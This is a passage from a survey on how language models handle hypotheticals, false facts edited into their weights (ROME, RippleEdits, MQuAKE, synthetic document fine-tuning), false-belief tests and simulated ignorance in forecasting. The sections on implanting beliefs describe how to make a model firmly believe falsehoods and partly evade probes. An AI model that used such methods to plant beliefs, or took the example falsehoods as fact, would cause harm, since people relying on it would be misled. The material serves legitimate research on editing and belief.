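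*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) comes closest to testing the effect of framing alone. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty kept the content of a short text the same and changed only its grammatical form. For example, bigos is a Polish stew, but a text might state that bigos is a cake, that it is not a cake, that it could have been a cake, or what would follow if it were a cake. Other versions used an invented word, "Zorg", that the models knew nothing about. The prompt told GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral to answer from the text or reply "None".

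If a model is told to use only the text, and the text only considers what would follow if bigos were a cake, the correct reply to "What is bigos?" is "None", because the text doesn't say what bigos is. The model can go wrong by answering "cake", which treats the supposition as fact, or "stew", which ignores the instruction.

All the models handled plain statements and denials about invented things well, but made many more mistakes when the text was hypothetical. The models had no memories of the invented things, so a conflict with memory can't explain those mistakes. They had trouble distinguishing what the text supposed from what it asserted. Real subjects added a second problem, because some models that had reliably followed a plain false statement fell back on memory when the same content appeared in a hypothetical. A model that follows false documents may therefore still mishandle hypotheticals.

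Basmov and colleagues tested whether models keep a supposition separate from the facts, but didn't ask them to reason inside it, for example by saying what bigos would be in the supposed case. The models they tested date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

Less is known about framing a claim as someone's report. Augenstein found that models made more use of real documents from fact-checking sites, probably because these are direct and assertive. References to outside sources made little difference. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) study how the named source affects a model's choice between two conflicting documents, but not its choice between a document and its own memory.

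None of these studies tests the same false sentence after "suppose that", "a report states that" and "it is true that". A tester could use "Paris is in Italy" with each opening, then ask where the Eiffel Tower would be if the sentence were true and where it really is. A model that separates the hypothetical from the facts should answer "Italy" and then "France" every time. One that only follows the prompt would answer "Italy" to both questions, and one that relies only on memory would answer "France" to both.

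## False facts written into a model's weights

Belief editing puts a false statement in a model's weights instead of its prompt. An edited model might answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The original aim was to correct outdated facts without retraining. Safety researchers now also plant falsehoods, for example to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors.

Editing also helps test why hypotheticals are hard. A model asked to suppose that the tower is in Rome still has the true location stored in its weights, while an edited model, in principle, does not. If the difficulty comes from conflict with memory, the edited model should infer the consequences more easily.

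A good edit changes the answers that depend on the edited fact and leaves the others alone. After the edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model asked for directions from Berlin to the tower should give a route to Rome, however the user words the question. It should still place the Louvre in Paris and give the tower's original height and builder. Reasoning inside a hypothetical also requires a model to override some of what it knows while still using the facts that the premise leaves unchanged.

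### ROME and the rank-one update

In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model gave a wrong answer, then restored the model's internal state at one word and one layer at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the name often recovered the right answer. Most of that effect came from the multilayer perceptron, the part of each layer that processes each word separately.

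The perceptron works in two steps. The first turns the network's state at a word into a long list of numbers, the key. The second multiplies the key by a matrix W to get another list, the value, which carries information about the subject to later layers. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table and add one entry to it with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

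- W is the old matrix and Ŵ the new one.
- k is the subject's key and v is the value that should now go with it.
- C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia.
- Λ is the required change in the value, v − Wk, divided by a number that gives it the right size.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row is the simplest possible change to a matrix, which mathematicians call rank one.

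To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method goes through three steps:

1. *Find the key.* The model reads "The Eiffel Tower" after about 50 short random texts, and k is the average key at the word "Tower".
2. *Find the value.* A search adjusts v until the model predicts "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". A penalty discourages any change in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
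3. *Update the matrix.* Multiplying Ŵ by k now gives exactly v.

The formula also shows what happens to other subjects. For another key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction formed by the last two terms is 1 when q equals k and close to 0 when the keys have little in common. If it were 0.2 for the Louvre, the Louvre would get a fifth of the tower's change, perhaps too little for the model to place it in Rome.

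After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J gave train directions from Berlin to Rome and placed the tower across from the Vatican. Meng and colleagues also tested 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. Similar subjects, such as the Louvre, kept their real answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also inserted the facts, but it lowered that figure to 40.4%.

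### A tower in both cities

The edit depends on the prompt naming the Eiffel Tower. According to the online post *But is it really in Rome?*, a prompt that asks about Rome's sights without naming the tower gets an answer about the Colosseum, as it would from an unedited model. When asked about Paris, the model still puts the tower there. This follows from the formula, because the edit is tied to the key that "Eiffel Tower" produces, and "Paris" produces a different key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that each direction of a fact needs its own edit.

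The same post describes an edit to where cheese comes from. The edit did not affect "fromage", the French word for cheese, but sometimes affected "cheddar" and "feta". ROME therefore seems to edit whatever has a similar key, which may be broader or narrower than the concept the editor intended.

### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested such consequences systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with around 20 to 25 questions about each edit. The table shows the six kinds of question for an edit that gives the musician Prince a brother called Nicholas Carminowe.

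| What the question tests | Example of a correct result |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's siblings now include Prince |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a brother called Nicholas |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson also has this brother |
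| Other answers that remain true | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits where the model could repeat the new fact and questions it had answered correctly before the edit, so ignorance can't explain the failures. Besides ROME, they tested MEMIT, which spreads ROME's update over several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the change in weights. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the method and the set of facts.

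The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. On GPT-2, ROME preserved only 37.6% of the other facts about the edited subject, well below the 75.4% that Meng and colleagues found for similar subjects. The scoring differs, since RippleEdits requires the model to write the right answer, not just rate it above the false one. But ROME itself also makes such damage likely, because the value v carries many facts about the tower at once, and the penalty in step 2 protects only what kind of thing the tower is.

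Cohen and colleagues compared these methods with a prompt that began "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The prompt left the weights unchanged, which made the test an ordinary hypothetical. Prompting beat ROME by an average of more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-3, which they could only prompt, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three sets of facts.

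In a sample of LLaMA's remaining wrong answers to the "Imagine that" prompt, 71% were non-answers such as "unknown", and only 11% gave the old answer. With ROME, 20.5% gave the old answer. So falling back on the original fact caused a minority of the errors with either method.

### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. One question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. The real answer is Emeryville, California, because Andrew Stanton created the film and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two edits change the film's creator to James Watt and the location of the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Watt worked for the university, so the answer becomes Beijing.

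The main test used 3,000 chains of two to four facts, with one or more edits in each. GPT-J could recall every unedited fact in these chains. The table shows its results in per cent. A model got credit for a chain if it correctly answered any of three wordings of the question.

| Method | New facts recalled | Whole chains with every fact recalled | Chain questions answered | With chain of thought |
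|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly. After ROME's edits, it recalled every fact in 84.6% of the chains. If it had combined edited facts as well as real ones, it would have answered about 34% of the questions correctly (40.5% of 84.6%), but it scored 7.4%. Part of the difference may arise because the unedited model had read some of the final answers in its training text and didn't need to combine facts, whereas no training text gives Beijing as the answer to the WALL-E question.

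Writing out the steps raised ROME's score to 19.9%, probably because each step names the next subject and so produces the key that ROME edited. Without those steps, the network has to identify James Watt internally, and may do so only after the edited layer has run. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also attributes such failures to the pathways that use a fact rather than to its storage. Its method finds the relevant connections and trains them on multi-step questions about the edited fact, which substantially improved performance.

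Zhong and colleagues' remedy, MeLLo, keeps the new facts in a separate list instead of editing the weights. The model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each from memory, looks up the closest entry in the list and changes its answer if the two disagree. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the chain questions, about as many as the unedited model. Its score fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 chains, because the right entry was harder to find.

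### Which consequences are the right ones?

Both benchmarks assume that each question has a correct answer after the edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that there often isn't one. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. This is the problem of which facts a counterfactual holds fixed, and simple edits raise it too. An edit that moves the British prime minister out of 10 Downing Street, for example, leaves open where he or she lives instead.

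More drastic edits have consequences that nobody can list. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and whether NASA lied about it. Hase and colleagues want editing methods to work even in such cases, because the hardest edits are the best test of control over a model, but there is no set of correct answers to check the results against. Editing methods also lack context. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and whether someone moved it there from Seattle, but an editing method gets only the sentence.

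RippleEdits is vulnerable to this objection. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of its questions for grammar and for whether the answer was the right type, such as a city for a capital, but not for whether people would agree that the answer follows. One of their illustrations, that moving Rome to France should change the language spoken in Rome, is as ambiguous as the question about Paris and Spain.

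The objection doesn't excuse every failure, though. If an edited model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when asked about the tower but in Paris when asked about Paris, it is inconsistent whichever imagined world we choose. Some consequences also hold in every imagined world because they follow from the meaning of a word. For example, if Nicholas is Prince's brother, Prince must be Nicholas's sibling.

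Another reply is to test models in an artificial world where the answers are exact. Hase and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on sentences generated from a database of facts, then fitted a Bayesian model, which calculates probabilities from evidence, to the same data. They used the Bayesian model to calculate how likely each related fact should be after an edit. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from these, so badly chosen questions don't fully explain its failures.

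An editor can also describe the false world in more detail. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the description could specify whether the year would change length or something else would preserve it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, answer such questions in advance with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false fact is true. This settles many ambiguities, but a more detailed description leaves the model fewer consequences to work out.

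### Teaching a false fact with thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) starts from the universe context. Slocum and colleagues based their version on a method that Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2025. One of their false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

1. A language model writes the universe context and proposes types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
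2. It drafts about 40,000 documents that take the fact for granted, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag before each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the edited model tends to bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.
4. They train the target model to predict this text, much as in its original training.

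The documents for one fact total about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate. ROME needs only a sentence, but it changes the model's response to just one key. Thousands of documents present the fact in many contexts, including a recipe that never mentions a dispute over temperature.

Variety in the training documents matters more than repetition. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but substantially worse on distant consequences. Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference, so the credibility of the sources apparently didn't affect what the model learned.

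### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and grouped them by plausibility:

- *Events after the model's training data ends*, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries.
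- *Earlier events*, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- *Subtle technical errors*, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- *Egregious errors*, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers compared SDF with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they had to break each universe context into single-sentence facts.

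The first measure is whether the model uses the false fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. In the cake example, the model might be asked to write code for a smart oven, explain the safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped unclear answers.

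The second measure is whether the model keeps the belief when challenged. One prompt tells the model that someone has just trained it on something false and to answer with what it "actually" believes. Another asks it to find the errors in a text that contains the false fact. In a third test, Claude argues against the fact over four turns of conversation.

For the third measure, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones by the model's activations, then applied it to the implanted fact. They also trained a stricter, "adversarial" probe to detect any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B for this test.

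| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in tasks and distant reasoning | Good, but weaker on egregious facts | Poor | Good, but weaker on egregious facts |
| Survival under challenge | Poor | Poor | Good, except for some egregious facts |
| Ordinary probe | Looks true, except for the most egregious facts | Poor | Looks true, except for the most egregious facts |
| Adversarial probe | Usually detects the falsehood | Usually detects the falsehood | Misses most of the false events but detects the other falsehoods |

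The implanted facts could influence conclusions about distantly related questions. A model that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. In debates, SDF models often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the universe context.

AlphaEdit works best with short facts about one subject, but Slocum and colleagues gave it whole stories, so its poor results don't prove that editing individual weights can't work. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact didn't consistently help.

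SDF worked least well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. SDF worked better for false statements to which the unedited model assigned a higher probability. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests.

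Slocum and colleagues broke the adversarial probe into more interpretable parts, some of which responded to hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore represent some implanted falsehoods a little like suppositions, even though it uses them as facts. But the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected this style instead.

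### Why prompting looked strong, then shallow

Stating the fact in the prompt got the best scores in RippleEdits, yet Slocum and colleagues call the resulting belief shallow. RippleEdits tests whether a model can infer what follows from the new fact, and prompting also did well when Slocum and colleagues tested this. It fell behind when they tested whether the model would stand by the fact. They also compared prompting with SDF, a stronger competitor that RippleEdits did not include.

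In a hypothetical, though, a model should give up the premise when asked what it actually believes. Slocum and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to pretend the false fact was true. The prompted model scored well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinise its answers. They take this as evidence that SDF models aren't merely pretending. It is also evidence that the prompted model kept the pretence separate from the facts.

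The debate is harder to interpret. If someone objects that cakes don't bake at 450°F, a good reasoner who is supposing that they do would reply that it is only a supposition. A prompted model that gives in may lose track of the supposition in a long discussion. But the prompts in the main comparison tried to persuade the model that the fact was true, so giving in to a good argument could have been sensible.

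### What reasoning does to an edit

As with altered puzzles, a chain of thought can lead an edited model back to the original fact. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an edit could make a reasoning model produce the right next word, but the model's reasoning then often brought back the outdated fact. Other cases showed a new kind of error, in which the model made up a plausible explanation to reconcile the edit with everything else it had written.

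One would expect this from an edit tied to particular wordings. If a model with the Rome edit begins its reasoning with "Gustave Eiffel's company built a tower in Paris", the old fact is now in the text and can influence every later step, even though it wasn't in the prompt.

*CRANE* (2026) describes a similar failure in reasoning models that also take images. When an edited fact contradicted a picture, the model could repeat the fact in a simple test but rejected it in its chain of thought because of the picture. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a person with a mistaken belief should also change their mind on seeing good evidence against it.

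Slocum and colleagues found that facts implanted with SDF were much more stable. They implanted six false facts in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and told it to think critically about what it knew. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. In one answer about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but chose 450°F. It rarely reversed an early conclusion, whether true or false. The editing method therefore seems to matter more than whether the model reasons. However, six facts and one model are a small sample, and stronger models reason for far longer.

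### Holding a falsehood and entertaining one

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) make the most direct comparison so far. SDF needs a new round of training for each set of false facts, but they trained Qwen3-8B only once, on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag to test whether the model would treat them as its own knowledge.

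An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its chain of thought. On simple questions, the original model's answers met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The trained model also invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as out of date. When users pushed back over several turns, it backed down more often than a model that had learned the fact through ordinary SDF.

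The test counts it as a failure when a model writes "according to the provided facts" and then draws the right conclusion, even though that model has handled a supposition well. The original model's 9% therefore doesn't measure how well it reasons from a premise. In a smaller experiment, it acted on the tagged fact in 30% of its answers but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The tag also isn't an instruction to suppose anything.

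Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal states while it processed answers based on the tagged fact. The original model's states showed clear signs that it was treating the fact as false. The trained model's states showed about as few of these signs as they did for a true fact, so training had apparently changed more than the model's wording. But someone reasoning inside a hypothetical should still know that the premise is false, so the signs in the original model don't in themselves make it worse at such reasoning.

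None of these studies shows that a model reasons more easily from a falsehood written into its weights than from one it is told to imagine. Models were worse at inferring a fact's consequences after a ROME edit than when a prompt told them to imagine the same kind of fact. SDF did about as well as a persuasive prompt on distant consequences. Its clear advantage was that the model kept using the fact without a reminder and defended it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues didn't report how their "pretend" prompt did on distant consequences, which would have been the fairest comparison.

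Making a false fact persist in the weights can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models about various things, including places such as Hogwarts and names they had made up. Models that had learned a single false fact through ordinary SDF became worse at the task, while the model trained with tags kept most of its ability. A supposition that stays in the prompt avoids this risk because it doesn't change the weights.

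Training a model to believe a falsehood may help so little because it leaves related knowledge in place. A model trained on an egregious falsehood, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, keeps what it has learned about orbits, tides and the length of the year, all of which fits an inverse square law. When it works out a distant consequence of the false law, its answer still depends on which of those facts it keeps, just as it would if a prompt had only asked it to suppose the law was different.

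## Predicting agents whose beliefs differ from the model's

Predicting what a mistaken person will do is also reasoning inside a hypothetical, but the premise isn't stated. The predictor has to infer it from what the person has seen or heard.

### One story in four steps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-sentence story in which a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The question is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. She will pay, and the table shows how a predictor could reach that answer.

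| Step | Correct result | Where leakage could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what Mary has seen | Only the outside of a closed can | The model assumes that Mary knows whatever the story told the reader |
| Set aside what she doesn't know | The mould plays no part in her thinking | The mould stays among the facts in use |
| Draw consequences from her beliefs | She expects ordinary chips | She has a reason to hesitate |
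| Infer her action | She pays | She reports the mould |

As in the Paris question, the model has to override one fact while still using most of what it knows, for example that shops expect payment. Here the fact to override is in the prompt, one sentence earlier, whereas the fact that conflicts with a user's belief that Paris is in Italy is in the model's weights. A model might cope with one kind of conflict and not the other.

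### When someone states a false belief

The easiest case is when the person says what they believe. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks about facts, beliefs and knowledge. A question might state "I believe that Paris is in Italy" and ask whether the speaker believes this. The correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false. Other questions replace "I" with a name such as Mary.

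GPT-4o correctly acknowledged 98.2% of true first-person beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. It acknowledged about 87% of false third-person beliefs. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covers 24 models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, but only 1.6% less likely for third-person beliefs. For older models, the drop was 38.6% for first-person beliefs and 15.5% for third-person beliefs.

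Newer models correctly answered 95% of questions about a third person's false beliefs but only 62.6% of questions about the user's own, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*. When they failed, they tended to correct the user's facts instead of answering the question. One explanation, which Suzgun and colleagues also suspect, is that developers train models to correct users' mistakes. The third-person results support this, because a model that couldn't represent a false belief would fail no matter who held it.

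The wording may also contribute. People rarely announce a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a model could reasonably take "Do I believe this?" as a request for a second opinion. Comparing the same models before and after instruction tuning would help separate the two explanations. Older models' 15.5% drop on false third-person beliefs also suggests that false content itself once caused some errors.

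A model can answer the third-person questions by repeating the belief in the prompt. High scores therefore show that the model can separate Mary's belief from the facts, but not that it can predict what Mary will do.

### Small changes to classic stories

False-belief stories require the model to infer what a character believes. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 handled such stories about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) then changed one or two details at a time in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

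| Version | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original story | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

"Chocolate" is the correct answer only in the original story. In the other versions, GPT-3.5 attributed a false belief to Sam that she had no reason to hold, probably because the stories resembled ones in which the character is always mistaken. The truth did not leak into these answers, because the truth is popcorn. A model makes the same kind of error when it gives the famous answer to an edited puzzle.

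In a clearer example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. Both then return. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark moved it himself.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score suggests. A machine that knows its times tables but fails at 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply, however many easy questions it gets right. The failures are a good reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 had a general method, but they don't show which step went wrong. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) altered the transparent-bag story bit by bit and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. In those cases, the error comes before the model reasons from the person's belief.

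Later models do better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes research in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks. It warns that the training data probably included many of the stories and that models sometimes fail on reworded versions. The online post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a new run of FANToM, a 2023 test in which someone leaves a conversation and misses what the others say next. Newer models did substantially better than older ones but still worse than people.

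### Naming a belief without using it

SimpleToM has three questions about each story. For Mary's story, they are whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether it was reasonable if she paid. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if all three reviewers agreed that it worked as intended, which left 1,147. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

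| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All six models nearly always recognised that the character didn't know the hidden fact, but they often predicted what someone who knew it would do. Each behaviour question had only two options, and the wrong one was always consistent with knowing the fact, so guessing can't explain a score well below 50%. GPT-3.5 got only 7.6% of these questions right, so it based almost all its answers on the hidden fact. GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview, so newer reasoning models don't reliably fix this problem.

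Chain of thought didn't always help either. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control instead of offering to help. Its reasoning described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the box held a snake, but did not address whether the neighbour could know. Across all the stories, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting behaviour to 62.8%, but slightly lowered Llama's, to 57.2%.

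Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness worked much better, raising accuracy in predicting behaviour to 82.8% for GPT-4o, 89.5% for Llama and 96.9% for Claude. These models could evidently infer an action from a belief when reminded of the belief, but they often failed to use it without prompting.

The judgement scores are harder to interpret because "reasonable" has two meanings. Paying for mouldy chips is reasonable given what Mary knows, but not given the facts. With the reminder, Claude's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, perhaps because the reminder showed which meaning was intended. Llama reached only 25.8%, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three questions more consistently than models did.

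Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked at how much of the gap three small open models could recover. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and brief extra training on an answered question raised it further to 69.7%. (Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the exact size of the gap depends on the method.)

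Putting an answered question in the prompt raised the behaviour score about as much, to 66.0%, but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The model had apparently learned something about one type of question rather than a general habit of reasoning from other people's beliefs. Saxena and colleagues caution that recovering a score doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, since the help supplies some of it.

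### Expecting people to be rational

A model can also attribute its own way of reasoning to other people. Suppose that someone can take $50 for certain or a 55% chance of $100. The gamble's expected value is its payoff multiplied by its probability:

0.55 × $100 = $55

Someone who always maximised expected value would gamble, but many people would take the $50 because they tend to avoid risk when a good outcome is already likely.

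Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared models' predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 such problems. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximises expected value, but only 0.48 with people's actual choices.

Chain of thought raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, since people do respond to payoffs and probabilities. But it also made the predictions far more rational than people's choices. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the model gave a single all-or-nothing prediction for each problem while people were divided. Asking the model what share of people would choose each gamble avoids that problem. This gave similar results, with predictions slightly further from expected value.

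When GPT-4o had to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen. It could therefore predict choices that don't maximize expected value when it didn't expect the decision-maker to be rational. Its error seems to come from wrongly assuming that people are rational, rather than from an inability to reason from a different assumption.

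People make a similar mistake. In a separate task, participants and models inferred someone's preferences from the objects that person had chosen, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.97. Liu and colleagues suggest that edited writing leads models to overestimate how well people make decisions.

Their models date from 2024. Bini and Jin (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. They tested the models' own decisions, so it remains unclear whether newer models also predict people better.

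### Pretending not to know later events

To measure how well a model forecasts without waiting years for the results, testers can ask it about past events and tell it to ignore everything that happened after a certain date. This works only if the model can reason as someone at that date would have.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the average success rate on each of their three question sets.

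| What the model has to ignore | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the question asks for | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that affected the answer | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, the planned date. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. The date in the prompt of the president question shows directly which fact must change, but for the Olympics question the model has to notice that its remembered answer depends on a later event, and it usually fails to.

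Reasoning models did much better on questions like the Olympics one. DeepSeek R1 succeeded about 70% to 72% of the time and o3 about 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that adding a recall step to the prompt also improved results, especially on these indirect questions.

Forecasts are a harder test because leakage can shift a probability without leaving any obvious sign. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They scored each forecast with the Brier score:

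Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The events in 201 of the questions came before the end of every model's training data. The events in the other 276 came after it, so no model could have known those outcomes.

Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They argue that if the instruction had worked perfectly, the models would have done equally well on both sets of questions. It removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the events they had learned about. The instruction worked best for business questions, where it removed 91% of the advantage, and worst for politics, where it removed 33%. Metaculus users, forecasting soon after each question opened, did almost equally well on the two sets, scoring 0.232 and 0.243.

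That comparison doesn't fully rule out a difference in difficulty. Someone who knew nothing of events after 2022 would find an event in 2025 harder to predict than one in 2023, because it is further away. The Metaculus users didn't have that problem, since they knew the news up to the day of their forecasts. The remaining 52% may therefore overstate the leakage.

Better evidence comes from questions about late 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covers but GPT-5.1's does not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model knew about. Both models answered the same questions, so the distance of the events can't explain DeepSeek's lead.

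Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it is using knowledge it was supposed to ignore. When the reasoning models wrote out their steps, 98.8% of their answers contained no explicit reference to later events, yet they kept a larger advantage on known events than the other models did (0.097 compared with 0.067). Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at simulating ignorance. But the reasoning models may just know more about the events, which would leave them a larger advantage even if they suppressed the same share of their knowledge.

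This also helps reconcile the result with reasoning models' success on questions like the Olympics one. The possible answers to that question were 2020 and 2021, and a model could work out which one depended on the pandemic, but it can't tell from a forecast of 4% instead of 15% what the forecast depended on. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) avoids the problem by using only models whose stated training cutoff comes before the events being forecast.

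### Pretending to be a pupil

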